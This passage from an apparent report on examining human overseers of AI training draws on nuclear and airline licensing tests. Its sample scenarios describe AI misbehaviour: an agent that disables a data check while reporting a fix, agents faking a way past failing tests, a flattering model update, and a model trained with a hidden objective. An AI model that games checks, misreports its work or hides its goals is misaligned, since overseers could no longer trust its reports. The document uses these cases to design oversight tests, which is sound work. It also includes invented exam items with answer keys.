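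The review is even weaker evidence about individual applicants. Scores had a standard deviation of 14 points, but if every applicant had known exactly 87.5 per cent of the material, luck alone would have produced about 13 points on a test of six or seven questions. Nearly 11 per cent of applicants scored below 70 per cent, but two mistakes on a six-question test are enough to do that. The review can estimate what the whole group knew, but the old 50-question paper was much better for identifying a candidate who didn't understand reactor physics.

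Reviewers also checked 96 fundamentals questions from 14 examinations and found flaws in nine, several of which came from the old bank. One question, about what a temperature sensor would display if its circuit broke, was written for a simple textbook circuit. The plant's real circuit was more complicated and behaved differently, but the examination team learned this only from comments made after the examination. Anderson (2026), in the *Operator Licensing Program Office Update*, still lists caution with the old bank as a lesson for question writers and says the NRC will keep collecting data on operators' fundamentals through 2027.

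The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) credits the merger with making questions more relevant to the job, easing scheduling and saving money. These are gains in how the NRC runs its examinations, but the auditors did not test what operators knew.

Even the old examination did not guarantee lasting knowledge. In December 2022 a crew starting up a reactor withdrew the control rods too far and exceeded the plant's limit on how fast power may rise. The NRC linked parts of the event to basic reactor theory, and the operators had earned their licences under the earlier rules.

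### Three questions for an AI overseer

The three sample questions below are for the person who approves changes to a training recipe. Like the reactor paper, they concern one particular system. Suppose its training program saves a copy of the model every 2,000 steps, where a step is one small update to the model.

The first tests recall:

How often does the training program save a copy of the model?

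- A. Every 500 steps
- B. Every 1,000 steps
- C. Every 2,000 steps
- D. Every 5,000 steps

The answer is C. The question is easy to write and mark, but an overseer could look up the number in seconds, so an exam should contain few questions like it.

The second tests comprehension:

Corrupted text entered the training data at step 9,300. The team noticed at step 11,500 and removed it. Which saved copy should training restart from to remove the effects of the corrupted text and lose as little work as possible?

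- A. Step 6,000
- B. Step 8,000
- C. Step 10,000
- D. Step 12,000

The answer is B. A candidate who just picks the latest copy will choose C, which the corrupted text has already affected. A writer could reuse the question by moving the fault to step 10,300. C would then be the right answer, and anyone who had memorised the old answer would get it wrong.

The third tests diagnosis:

A team trains three models with its old recipe and three with a new one, using equal computing time. On the usual mathematics test, the old-recipe models score 61, 62 and 63, and the new-recipe models score 67, 68 and 69. On 500 freshly written problems of the same kind, both groups average 60. Which explanation fits all of these results?

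- A. The new recipe had more computing time.
- B. The new training text contained questions from the usual test.
- C. The new recipe improved the models' general mathematical ability.
- D. The fresh problems were harder than the usual test.

The answer is B. The equal computing time rules out A. If C were true, the new recipe would also lead on the fresh problems. D is the most tempting wrong answer, because harder problems would lower all the scores, but it doesn't explain why the new recipe's lead disappeared.

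Questions of the third kind take longest to write. They can also be wrong in the same way as the temperature-sensor question, because a company's real pipeline may not work as the writer assumes. Someone should therefore check each answer against the current code shortly before the examination.

### Why the paper must be unaided

A capable AI system would answer all three questions in moments. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam in 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. If candidates could consult one, their marks would depend mainly on which system they used.

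Overseers will have AI at work, but part of their job is to notice when it is wrong. A written examination without AI checks that they know enough to disagree with it. An overseer who can spot the leaked test questions only by asking an AI will miss them whenever the AI does, and a second AI system may have the same blind spot. The examination can't show how well someone works with AI tools, which would need a practical test.

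Candidates working unaided can still have reference material. The NRC gives candidates equations and steam tables, and allows diagrams or extracts from procedures where these don't give answers away. An overseer could likewise have the code, the run logs and a calculator on a computer with no network connection. The NRC's rules for the exam room would apply almost unchanged. Staff lock away electronic devices and clear the memory of programmable calculators, and the invigilator may not read or mark papers while candidates are writing. The rules would not allow candidates to take the paper at home, where an invigilator watching through a webcam could easily miss a second screen.

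## Oral examination and the judgement of examiners

A multiple-choice paper records which answer a candidate picked, but not why. Reactor and airline examiners also question candidates face to face, so they can follow up a doubtful answer. But the result then depends partly on the examiner.

### Walking through a task

At a reactor, most of this questioning happens during job performance measures, which are single tasks that a candidate performs or talks through while an examiner watches. Under the NRC's examination standards, first-time applicants do 15, and operators moving up to the senior licence do 10. Most take place in the control room or simulator, and the rest elsewhere in the plant.

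The examiner describes the state of the plant, names the task and tells the candidate which steps to perform and which only to describe. Candidates may consult procedures and drawings, but they must know some things from memory, such as the first actions in an emergency. They say aloud what they are doing and seeing. A few tasks have a strict time limit, and candidates get at least twice the expected time for the others.

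Out in the plant, candidates usually have to describe an action instead of taking it. They must describe something an examiner could verify, such as turning a valve's handwheel clockwise and watching the stem move inward until the wheel resists. The NRC gives no credit for pointing at the valve and saying it is closed. The examiner replies only with what a person standing there would see or hear, such as a red light coming on.

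Examiners can easily give away whether a candidate is right. The NRC warns them about their tone of voice, and about suddenly speaking faster or more slowly when a candidate makes a mistake. They also keep their notes out of sight. Operators at many plants ask a colleague to check a step before they take it, and a candidate may ask the examiner to do the same. The examiner only acknowledges the request, whether the step is right or wrong.

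To pass a task, the candidate must get every critical step right. A candidate who misses one can still pass by noticing and correcting the mistake, provided it did no harm to the plant. Choosing the critical steps in advance is difficult. The Comanche Peak plant in Texas (CPNPP) objected when a draft of the current standards required two critical steps in each task, because this could add a step without making the task any more important to safety. It also pointed out that task writers can predict how candidates will succeed more easily than how they will fail.

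### What a follow-up question adds

A candidate might complete every step by memorising the procedure, so the examiner can ask follow-up questions. The answers must show a satisfactory understanding of the system. These questions have no fixed time limit, but the NRC does not let candidates search the manuals indefinitely.

Suppose a candidate has correctly described closing a valve by hand. The examiner says that the handwheel has gone stiff but a meter further down the pipe still shows water flowing, and asks what this means. A candidate who has only memorised the procedure may insist that the valve is shut because the wheel has stopped turning. One who understands the valve knows that the stiffness shows only that the stem has stopped moving. There may be debris inside the valve, water may be arriving by another route, or the meter may be faulty, so this candidate will check other evidence,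 such as the level in the supply tank. The operators at Three Mile Island needed to question their indicator light in the same way.

In an airline type rating test, the oral part normally comes before the flying. The examiner asks about the aircraft's systems, limits and performance. For example, an airliner may have a generator on each of its two engines and a third on a small auxiliary engine in the tail. The examiner might ask what happens if one engine's generator fails. A well-drilled candidate answers that another generator takes over the load. The examiner then adds that the auxiliary engine was already out of order before take-off. The candidate should realise that one more failure would leave the aircraft on emergency power, and that it may be time to land.

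### Who asks the questions

A nuclear plant may draft both the written exam and the job performance measures. The NRC has to approve the measures, and its own examiners conduct and grade the test. These examiners may know the plant much less well than the candidates do, and the NRC asks candidates to help their examiner follow the site's safety and radiation rules. Examiners study the relevant systems beforehand so they can think of useful follow-up questions, and those new to a plant should normally attend a trial run or visit the site. Anderson says the NRC also trains its examiners every two years and audits selected examinations.

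One examiner writes up each candidate's performance and recommends a pass or a fail. The chief examiner then reviews the record and makes the final recommendation. If the chief examiner wrote the first recommendation, someone else must make the final one.

Plant staff must sign a security agreement before they learn the details of any part of the examination, and once they know those details they may not teach or coach the candidates. In answers to questions from the industry, the NRC says that this rules out all on-the-job training, so a candidate should not stand a training shift under these staff. They also may not give hints, such as saying that one practice paper will not overlap with another. A leak counts as a breach even if accidental, and the NRC can cancel the results.

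Airlines depend much more on their own people. The FAA does not have enough inspectors to test every pilot, so it authorises experienced pilots to act as examiners. Some are independent and charge a fee. Others work for an airline and conduct type rating tests for its pilots, while the airline's check pilots carry out routine checks and supervise new captains. FAA inspectors approve the examiners and check pilots, observe them at work and can withdraw their authority. European rules forbid examiners to conduct a test if they feel their objectivity may be affected, so the rule relies on examiners to recognise their own bias.

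The airline examiner knows the aircraft thoroughly but may work for a company that is short of pilots. The reactor examiner has no such employer but must learn an unfamiliar plant from documents and a few visits.

### How often examiners agree

Research suggests that experienced airline pilots can judge the same performance differently. In *Peer Assessment of Aviation Performance* (2015), Wolff-Michael Roth and Timothy Mavin asked 18 pilots to rate a captain in a recorded simulator flight. Six were first officers, six captains and six flight examiners, and they worked in pairs of the same rank. Their ratings varied considerably. The pairs noticed different things and gave different weight to the same events, though they generally had good reasons for their judgements. Nine pairs is a small sample, and they were rating flying, not answers to questions. Still, the result suggests that choosing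 sensible examiners is not enough to remove disagreement. Many airlines have their evaluators score the same recorded flight and then discuss the differences.

Agreement figures can also make examiners look more consistent than they are. Suppose two examiners separately judge the same 100 candidates, and each fails ten. If they agree on 90 candidates, they both failed only five, and each failed another five whom the other passed. If each had failed ten at random, they would still have agreed about 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Anyone testing examiners of AI overseers should therefore report how often the examiners agree about failures, as well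 as how often they agree overall.

### A disputed failure at Vogtle

Charlissa Smith, a former Army officer who had worked in the chemistry department of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, first sat the senior operator examination in 2011. Her case is unusually well documented because she eventually took the NRC to a hearing. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2014) describes how her examiners graded her and what they said to one another about it.

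In 2011 Smith passed all 15 job performance measures and the simulator test but failed the written paper, as did five others in her group. The NRC usually excused people who had failed only the written paper from repeating the operating test. The regional office responsible for Vogtle had refused only one of 47 waiver requests in seven years. But Smith's examiners thought her simulator performance had been weak and had discussed failing her despite her passing scores. The regional office told her employer that it would probably refuse her a waiver, so the company made final requests only for the other five.

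Smith took the whole examination again in 2012. Two of the examiners who had doubted her in 2011 were on the new team. This time she passed the written paper and all 15 tasks but failed on the simulator, where examiners gave scores of up to 3 in six areas.

| Part of the examination | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Written paper, overall (80 needed) | 79.59 | 89.00 |
| Written paper, senior questions (70 needed) | 64.00 | 92.00 |
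| Simulator: interpreting and diagnosing | 2.50 | 1.70 |
| Simulator: using procedures | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| Simulator: operating controls | 2.33 | 1.99 |
| Simulator: communicating | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Simulator: directing the crew | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| Simulator: applying the plant's operating limits | 3.00 | 2.20 |

A candidate normally needed more than 1.80 in every simulator area. Someone with a lower score for communication could still pass if that score was above 1.00 and every other score was at least 2.00. Smith scored below 2.00 in two other areas, one of them by a hundredth of a point.

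She appealed, and the NRC appointed three reviewers from outside the region. She passed in a September 2012 draft of their report. But her examiners had suggested two ways to grade her more severely. The first was to count a single error under more than one heading. They had not done this to any other candidate, and had written that doing it only to her would mean applying a different standard. The second concerned a relief valve that opened in the simulator because of a false pressure reading. Smith had turned the valve's switch the wrong way, then closed the valve about 30 seconds later when her supervisor told her to. Months after the test, the examiners reclassified this as an error on a critical task, which lowered her score further. The reviewers eventually adopted both changes, and the NRC confirmed her failure that November.

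Smith had also complained of bias, but a manager from the same region could not substantiate the complaint, according to an NRC summary (2013). The board found the manager's review seriously flawed. For instance, the manager wrote that one examiner had stayed impartial by not reading Smith's 2011 report, but the examiner testified that he had read it twice. He had also told the manager that Smith was unsafe.

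In March 2014 the board ordered the NRC to issue her licence, provided that she met the remaining requirements, such as those on health. It accepted that examiners could count an error once or several times, but held that they could not change methods for one person. It also ruled that the two examiners should have had no part in her second test. The rules barred anyone who had failed a candidate on the operating test from examining the retake. These two examiners had technically passed her, but the board concluded that they had already made up their minds.

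The ruling established that Smith had met the standard applied to her classmates. It did not settle whether her examiners were wrong about her ability. They may have noticed something the scores did not reflect, but if so, they needed to record and justify it at the time, by a standard they were willing to apply to everyone.

The NRC responded to the case by asking a team from headquarters and all four regions to examine the licensing process. According to *Commendable Effort* (Lochbaum, 2015), the team made 23 recommendations on consistent grading, waivers, appeals and the choice of examiners. The NRC adopted 22 of them and addressed the other in a different way. The NRC says that most of the changes in the next edition of its examination standards, published in 2017, came from this work.

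Later changes also aimed to make examiners more consistent. Before the current edition, NRC staff asked the industry to comment on a definition of "performance deficiency" meant to help examiners agree on what counted as a mistake. The definition ties each mistake to an established standard, such as a procedure or a learning objective. Examiners can still add a critical task if a candidate's actions on the simulator threaten the plant's safety, but they must now meet immediately after the run to decide whether to do so.

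In 2024 the NRC Office of the Inspector General found the agency's oversight of these examinations effective, efficient and reliable. Its auditors reviewed 15 requests for policy advice from 2023 and found that four exposed gaps in the guidance or forms, on administrative matters such as licence renewals and exemptions from parts of the examination. They interviewed examiners and observed one region's work, but did not test whether different examiners would give the same candidate the same result. The audit is reassuring about the NRC's procedures but provides little evidence about the kind of judgement in dispute at Vogtle.

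### An oral examination for an AI overseer

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a method that could form the basis of an oral examination. They worry that AI can now produce convincing safety documents that nobody involved really understands. Under their method, the person deciding whether to deploy a system writes a Personal Understanding Statement. It claims that the writer understands enough to make that particular decision, and it supports the claim by showing five abilities:

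- *Reason:* trace how the main conclusions follow from the evidence.
- *Explain:* describe the argument in the writer's own words.
- *Predict:* work out what would happen if the evidence or the circumstances changed.
- *Challenge:* find weaknesses in the argument.
- *Revise:* say how the argument would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible.

The writer applies these abilities to the system, the case for its safety, the decision and the reasons for framing it that way.

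The writer must also list in the statement what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does not, the gap can remain. If it does, the writer has to fill the gap, explain why someone else's understanding deserves trust, or hold off deciding. This requirement would suit an examination about AI, because even the best candidates will not fully understand how a large model works. If examiners penalised every admission of ignorance, candidates would learn to bluff.

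To check these abilities, Barrett and colleagues suggest asking people to defend their case without AI, or to respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw. A team of four spent 12 weeks working through an imaginary robotics company's decision about using an AI coding agent. They devised tests for all five abilities but have not yet tried them on decision makers, so nobody knows whether the tests can identify people who understand a decision well. One encouraging sign was that preparing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build.

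The following short oral is invented and based on the five abilities. A team wants to raise the share of mathematical text in a model's training data from 10 to 20 per cent without changing the total amount. It has trained three small models on each mixture. The average mathematics score rose from 62 to 68, with little variation within each group. In a safety test of 200 dangerous requests, a model trained on the old mixture refused 192 and one trained on the new mixture refused 190. An AI wrote a summary concluding that the change "has no effect on safety". The candidate has an hour to study the results and code without AI, then answers these questions in person.

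| Ability | Question | Satisfactory answer | Unsatisfactory answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | What is the team changing? | Mathematics doubles, so all other text shrinks from 90 to 80 per cent of the total | Mentions only the extra mathematics |
| Reason | What is the best evidence that it helps? | The gap between the groups is large compared with the variation within them | Repeats the summary's conclusion |
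| Predict | What if most of the text removed was in Spanish? | The model may get worse in Spanish, and tests in English would not reveal it | Expects no problem because the mathematics score rose |
| Challenge | Do you accept the summary's claim about safety? | No, because 200 requests are too few to rule out a small but important increase in harmful answers | Accepts it because the two results are close |
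| Revise | With 4,000 requests, refusals fall from 96 to 91 per cent. What now? | Withholds approval and says what evidence would justify reconsidering | Approves because mathematics improved |
| Record gaps | What do you still not understand here? | Names a real gap and says whether the decision depends on it | Claims to understand everything, or lists gaps without saying which ones matter |

A candidate who has heard about the examination might have memorised the phrase "too few requests". The examiner can follow up by asking how many requests would be enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. A good answer is several thousand, though the exact number matters less than the explanation that chance alone could easily produce a gap that size in a smaller test.

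The marking guide could make the Challenge and Revise questions critical, so that a candidate who failed either would fail the oral. Someone who explains a change well but still approves it after the safety result gets worse should not be approving changes. Two examiners should mark the answers separately before they compare notes. If a candidate raises a good objection that the guide's writers missed, the examiners should add it to the guide and check whether it affects anyone they have already marked.

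### Who could examine AI overseers?

Many of the people best able to ask these questions work for the companies whose staff they would examine. If a company examined its own overseers, as airlines often do with their pilots, the examiners would know its systems well. But they might hesitate to fail a colleague whose approval the company needed for its next training run. Experts from a competitor would have a different conflict of interest, and the company would be reluctant to show them its training methods. Former employees might own shares in their old company, and their knowledge could soon be out of date.

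The reactor arrangement seems a better starting point. The company could supply documents and draft questions, while outside examiners would approve the questions, conduct the oral exam and decide the result. Since a training pipeline can change faster than an outsider can learn it, someone from the company might sit in to correct factual errors. That person should have no vote, and should be someone who neither trained the candidate nor works in the same team.

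Outside examiners would still need access to confidential information. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can give independent experts this access but may also stop them from publishing much of what they find. An examiner could keep the technical details secret and publish only the result, as long as an appeal panel could see the full record.

Even then, there might not be enough examiners. Smith faced a team of three. If only six people were qualified to examine a particular kind of overseer, a candidate who failed once would need the other three for a fair retake, and nobody would be left to hear an appeal. Recording every oral would help, because people without the same specialist knowledge could check whether the examiners had followed the marking guide and treated candidates alike. The board in Smith's case did much the same. It compared the examiners' treatment of her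 with their own rules and with their treatment of her classmates, and did not need to test her again.

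## Testing people on a simulator

A candidate who calmly explains in an interview why a training run should stop might still let it continue when alarms are sounding and a colleague wants a decision. To see how people act under pressure, reactor and airline examiners watch them handle emergencies in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. A reactor operating test must sample from 13 abilities listed in a federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw. One is the ability to function within a control-room team, which a written exam can't test.

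### One reactor scenario from start to finish

The scenario below is an illustration that follows the NRC's guidance, and its backup pump failures come from an NRC example. A supervisor directs two operators, one at the reactor controls and one looking after the rest of the plant. All three may be candidates. The reactor is at full power, and the crew is test-running pump B, one of two backup pumps that can supply water to the steam generators. If the steam generators run dry, the reactor loses its normal means of removing heat.

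1. Pump B runs too fast and shuts itself down. The crew ends the test, and the supervisor works out which of the plant's operating limits now apply. A colleague reports by telephone that the pump would still work in an emergency.
2. A water-level sensor sticks at a false reading, and the automatic controls start adjusting the flow to match it. An operator has to notice that the other sensors disagree and take over by hand.
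3. One of the two main water pumps fails, so the crew has to reduce the reactor's power quickly.
4. The other main pump fails. The reactor should now shut down automatically but doesn't, and an operator has to shut it down by hand. The crew turns to the emergency procedures.
5. Backup pump A starts, runs too fast and stops. The crew has to remember pump B, reset it and restore the water supply.

A scenario like this normally lasts 60 to 90 minutes. At least one fault must come after the crew has opened the emergency procedures, and it should affect what they do next. Here, losing one pump leaves the crew with a single source of water, whereas it would matter little if three others were running.

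Examiners trigger most faults when the plant reaches a certain state or the crew takes a certain action. On a fixed timetable, faults can come so quickly that one hides the effects of another, or so slowly that the candidates become anxious while they wait. The NRC also prefers problems that get worse gradually, because when a pipe bursts without warning, operators have "little to do but watch the event unfold".

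Candidates usually go through two or three scenarios and change positions between them. A candidate applying directly for the senior licence must direct the crew and work the controls at least once each. Across all the scenarios, that candidate must respond to at least four instrument or component failures and two major accidents. Every scenario must be new or substantially changed, with at least two events that did not appear in the plant's previous two examinations.

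### Critical tasks and grades

Each scenario must include at least two critical tasks, which are actions important enough to safety to have their own measurable standard. In this example, the critical tasks are shutting down the reactor by hand and restoring the water supply. A critical task needs a cue for the crew to act, feedback on whether the action is working, and a realistic chance of success.

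It also needs a limit beyond which the candidate has failed. The NRC gives an example of a bad standard: "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), start pump XYZ". An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply. A better standard would require the crew to restore the water supply before the level falls so far that they must switch to a different emergency procedure. "Understands the situation" cannot be a standard, because an examiner can't observe understanding.

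Examiners grade senior candidates on the six areas in Charlissa Smith's results, and reactor operators on four. Each area has three or four parts, and the candidate starts with three points for each part. Examiners usually deduct one point for an ordinary mistake. They deduct two for a significant one, such as causing an avoidable automatic shutdown, and three for failing a critical task. They deduct less for mistakes in communication.

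Suppose a candidate for a reactor operator licence misreads the plant's condition and so fails a critical task. The diagnosis grade has three parts, weighted 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and the candidate scores 3, 0 and 3 on them. The grade is 0.33 × 3 + 0.34 × 0 + 0.33 × 3 = 1.98, just above the required 1.8. If the candidate also overlooks an abnormal reading, one of the 3s becomes a 2 and the grade falls to 1.65, which is a fail. Anyone who fails two critical tasks fails the whole simulator test, whatever their grades.

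Candidates lose points even for mistakes that a colleague corrects. Without this rule, a weak candidate could pass by being tested alongside a strong one. If the mistake involved a critical task, the examiners work out what would have happened if nobody had stepped in.

### Tasks that nobody could fail

Even specialists find these rules difficult to apply. In its 2024 review of the current examination standards, the NRC audited 14 operating tests from 2022 and 2023. It found two places where the writers should have marked a task as critical but had not. One such task was isolating a steam generator with a ruptured tube, an essential step in controlling that kind of accident. No candidate had made a mistake on these tasks, so the omissions did not change anyone's result.

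Two other critical tasks were impossible to fail. The guidance required that candidates be able to succeed at a task, but it didn't require that failure be possible. In one task, the candidate would fail only if the reactor's flow became unstable in a particular way, which the reviewer doubted the simulator could reproduce. In the other, the crew had to act before completing a certain step in a procedure, but the scenario prevented them from completing that step until they had acted.

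The NRC prefers limits based on safety, such as the point at which the plant loses a vital function. Examiners may agree on another limit, such as a number of minutes, if it is reasonable. The audited tests contained 27 such alternatives, six of which were time limits with no obvious basis. In two cases, the only documented reason was "agreement by management".

Serious failures were rare. The review found 11 failures of critical tasks and 27 significant mistakes in 75 operating tests. About 900 people probably took these tests, judging by attendance over nearly the same period. Plants may send only well-prepared candidates, or the scenarios may be too easy. The figures fit either explanation, so we can't tell from them how well the test separates good operators from bad ones.

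### The airline check

The simulator test for an airline type rating is closer to a series of set exercises. The examiner might have the pilot abandon one take-off, continue another after an engine fails, recover from an approaching stall, and land on one engine. Between exercises, the examiner can move the simulated aircraft straight to the next starting point.

In a typical exercise, an engine fails just after the aircraft has become too fast to stop on the runway. The pilot has to keep the aircraft straight with the rudder, lift off, raise the wheels and climb at the correct speed. On a later instrument approach, the pilot must stay within 5 knots of the chosen speed, and the needles that show the correct path may move no more than a quarter of the way across their scale.

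A pilot who fails one required task fails the test, whereas reactor examiners partly average a candidate's performance. The pilot test makes it easier to compare candidates, because everyone does much the same exercises within the same numerical limits. But the list of tasks is public, so every candidate expects an engine to fail on take-off. Many large American airlines also grade their crews on a complete simulated flight, which is more like the reactor test.

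### How closely the simulator must match

A simulator modelled on a particular plant must reproduce the control-room systems and consoles that the plant's operators use, and let them follow the plant's real procedures. The owner must test the simulator's behaviour against the plant's throughout the simulator's life and correct any differences. With the NRC's approval, examiners may use another simulator or the plant itself. Scenario writers may add faults, but the NRC does not let them change the simulator's physics for dramatic effect, for instance by making the fuel give off more heat than it should.

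The FAA grades full flight simulators from A to D. For level D, the highest, engineers record a real aircraft's movements and check that the simulator responds to the same control inputs in nearly the same way. During a normal take-off, for example, the simulator must stay within 3 knots of the recorded speed, 1.5 degrees of the recorded pitch and 20 feet of the recorded height. The FAA normally re-evaluates each simulator every year.

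This method is weakest where data are scarce. Flight tests provide plenty of measurements of ordinary flying, but far fewer of an airliner that has fully stalled. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* compares three ways of simulating a stalled Boeing 737. The first matched flight-test data. The second combined computer calculations, wind-tunnel measurements and the opinion of a test pilot who had stalled the real aircraft. The third added a tendency to roll to the existing simulator. Test pilots who had stalled a 737 themselves flew all three and judged them.

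The makers of a simulator for AI overseers could borrow both methods. They could recreate past incidents from a company's logs and check that the simulator shows the same warning signs in the same order. Then the people who dealt with those incidents could try it and say what was missing. There are no agreed tolerances for how closely a simulator must match a real AI pipeline, so somebody would have to set them.

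### When trained people meet something unexpected

Even a perfect copy of the cockpit doesn't reproduce an ordinary working day, because candidates know that something is about to go wrong. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams investigated how much this matters in a study published in 2013. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), they tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator on a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off.

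All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies came as they did in training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots responded more slowly and often struggled or made critical errors. They knew the procedures but had not learned to recognise when they needed them. They were evidently competent by the usual standard, and an examination that used only the familiar versions would have passed them all. The sample was small, however, and all the pilots flew the same type of aircraft.

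Researchers in the Netherlands later tested whether more varied practice helps. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour dealing with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. For ten of them, the instructors mixed up the failures, changed the details and did not say which failure was coming. The other ten knew what would fail and repeated the same exercises several times. All twenty pilots then faced a new situation, in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten.

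The pilots with varied practice had taken longer to identify some faults during training, so an instructor who judged by speed alone would have rated the wrong group higher. But the two groups were about equally good at handling a false speed reading, a problem neither had practised. Varied practice may help only with problems related to the ones practised. The final test came soon after training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

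*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes surprise from startle. Startle is an automatic physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, and it can develop slowly and silently. Either can be dangerous for a pilot. EASA warns that well-learned procedures can give way to "the first thing that comes to mind". AI overseers will mostly be surprised rather than startled, for example when a graph looks normal but shouldn't, so their examination wouldn't need to startle them.

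Training pilots in how to react to unexpected events has had mixed results. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) describes a course that taught pilots to relax physically, say aloud what they could see and hear, and then question their assumptions. It helped the 19 pilots who took it manage unexpected events in the study, and they said they planned to use the method. At follow-up, only a small percentage of them had used it when something unexpected happened at work.

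### Checklists or observed performance?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, be able to spot malfunctions, remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, and stop it when necessary. These rules cover systems in use rather than the development of new models, but they raise the same problem of how to check that somebody can oversee an AI.

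*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check human oversight. In the first, an auditor would use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had adequate training, knows the danger of trusting the system too much, and has a stop button. In the second, an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and stepped in.

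A checklist is easy to use, but a company could satisfy every item and still have an overseer who never notices a problem. Testing people requires expertise and time, and the results may not apply to another system or another kind of work. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing people when a checklist gives an unclear result. Their position paper includes no experiment.

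For AI overseers in development, this arrangement should probably be reversed, with a checklist for the equipment and a practical test for every person. An auditor can easily confirm that a stop button works, but will find it harder to tell whether the overseer would press it in time.

Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements have no clear right answer. For example, people disagree about what counts as fair. Planting known faults avoids this problem because the examiner knows what is wrong, but it works only for faults that somebody already knows how to create.

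### A simulator for AI overseers

The simplest simulator would replay a past training run. The candidate would see the graphs, messages and code changes in their original order and say when to intervene. A replay is cheap and realistic, but it cannot respond to the candidate's decisions. If the candidate stops the run at noon, the recording can't show what would have happened next.

The alternative is an isolated copy of the pipeline, which trains a small model and has no connection to the company's real models or data. Here the candidate can stop a run, restore an earlier version or withdraw an agent's permissions, and see the result. AI agents may not behave the same way twice, so two candidates could face different tests. Examiners could script the agents' faulty actions in advance and let the agents answer questions about everything else freely.

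In this invented scenario, the candidate takes over a training run from a colleague and supervises it for 90 minutes. Real runs can last weeks, so the examiner occasionally skips ahead. The NRC also allows this, provided that the crew gets a briefing on what has changed, and describes a scenario that skips more than 21 hours.

| Event | What a good candidate does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's error rate jumps briefly, then recovers | Compares it with earlier jumps and lets the run continue | Stopping the run without a reason counts as a mistake |
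| One group of machines shows exactly the same reading for an hour | Suspects the display and checks the machines directly | Before the next routine report |
| An agent says it has fixed a slow program, but has also switched off a check on incoming data | Restores the check and restricts the agent's access (critical) | Before the next batch of data enters training |
| Text copied from a test gets into the training data | Stops the run and returns to a clean saved version (critical) | Before the program sends the model to another team |

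The fourth and last event must not depend on a mistake in the third, or a good candidate would never face it. If the candidate has already restored the check, the examiner has to introduce the copied text by a route that the check doesn't cover.

Two rehearsals would catch the design errors that the NRC found in its own tests. In the first, an experienced overseer attempts both critical tasks and should finish them in time. In the second, someone sits at the desk and does nothing, and if that person passes either task, that task's limit is wrong.

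### Where the scenarios could come from

AI companies have published a few incident records that could serve the same purpose as the plants' event reports. In 2022, for instance, researchers at Meta released the logbook from training a large model called OPT-175B. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. At other times the training became unstable, and the team went back to an earlier saved version of the model and changed the settings. An examiner could use these entries to test whether a candidate knows when to wait, restart or go back.

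Another incident, which could be used in a scenario about release, is OpenAI's withdrawal in April 2025 of an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later explained that its usual evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The candidate would receive charts showing excellent results and one uneasy comment from a tester. A good candidate would delay approval until somebody had measured the behaviour that worried the tester.

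The agent failures that Bodkin and colleagues collected, such as faking a way past a failing test, could supply many shorter exercises. Examiners would need to change the details so that candidates who had read about an incident would not recognise it at once. They could also leave out technical details that might help someone cause the same failure deliberately.

### How many faults are enough?

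Researchers have already used planted faults to study how well people check AI's work. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had programmers insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. An AI model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. An examination for overseers should therefore include some faults that the company's own AI reviewer has missed, since the company most needs people to catch those.

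In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a fault that was harder to find. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, without access to its internals or training data. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but the exercise shows that examiners can plant faults in a model's behaviour as well as in its code.

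As with the written paper, luck matters less in a longer test. If the test has five faults and a pass requires finding at least four, then by the same calculation someone who finds 60 per cent of faults in the long run will pass with probability 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 34 per cent.

| Test | Passes if they usually find 90% of faults | Passes if they usually find 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 needed out of 5 | 92% | 34% |
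| 16 needed out of 20 | 96% | 5% |

The 20 faults also need to differ from one another. If five of them involve test questions in the training data, a candidate who doesn't know how to look for these will probably miss all five, and the examiner will learn less from the test than its length suggests. A candidate could also pass while missing four faults, so finding each of the most dangerous ones should be a critical task that every candidate must complete to pass.

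The examiner should mix the 20 faulty changes with, say, 40 sound ones and allow no more than four wrong rejections, because a candidate who rejected everything would find all 20 faults. A candidate who wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound changes would stay within that limit about 95 per cent of the time, while one who rejects 25 per cent would do so only about 2 per cent of the time.

Nobody could properly examine 60 changes during a 90-minute emergency, so the test would need two parts, like the reactor test. Short exercises over a day or two would measure how reliably the candidate finds faults. Two or three longer scenarios would show whether the candidate acts in time when several things go wrong at once.

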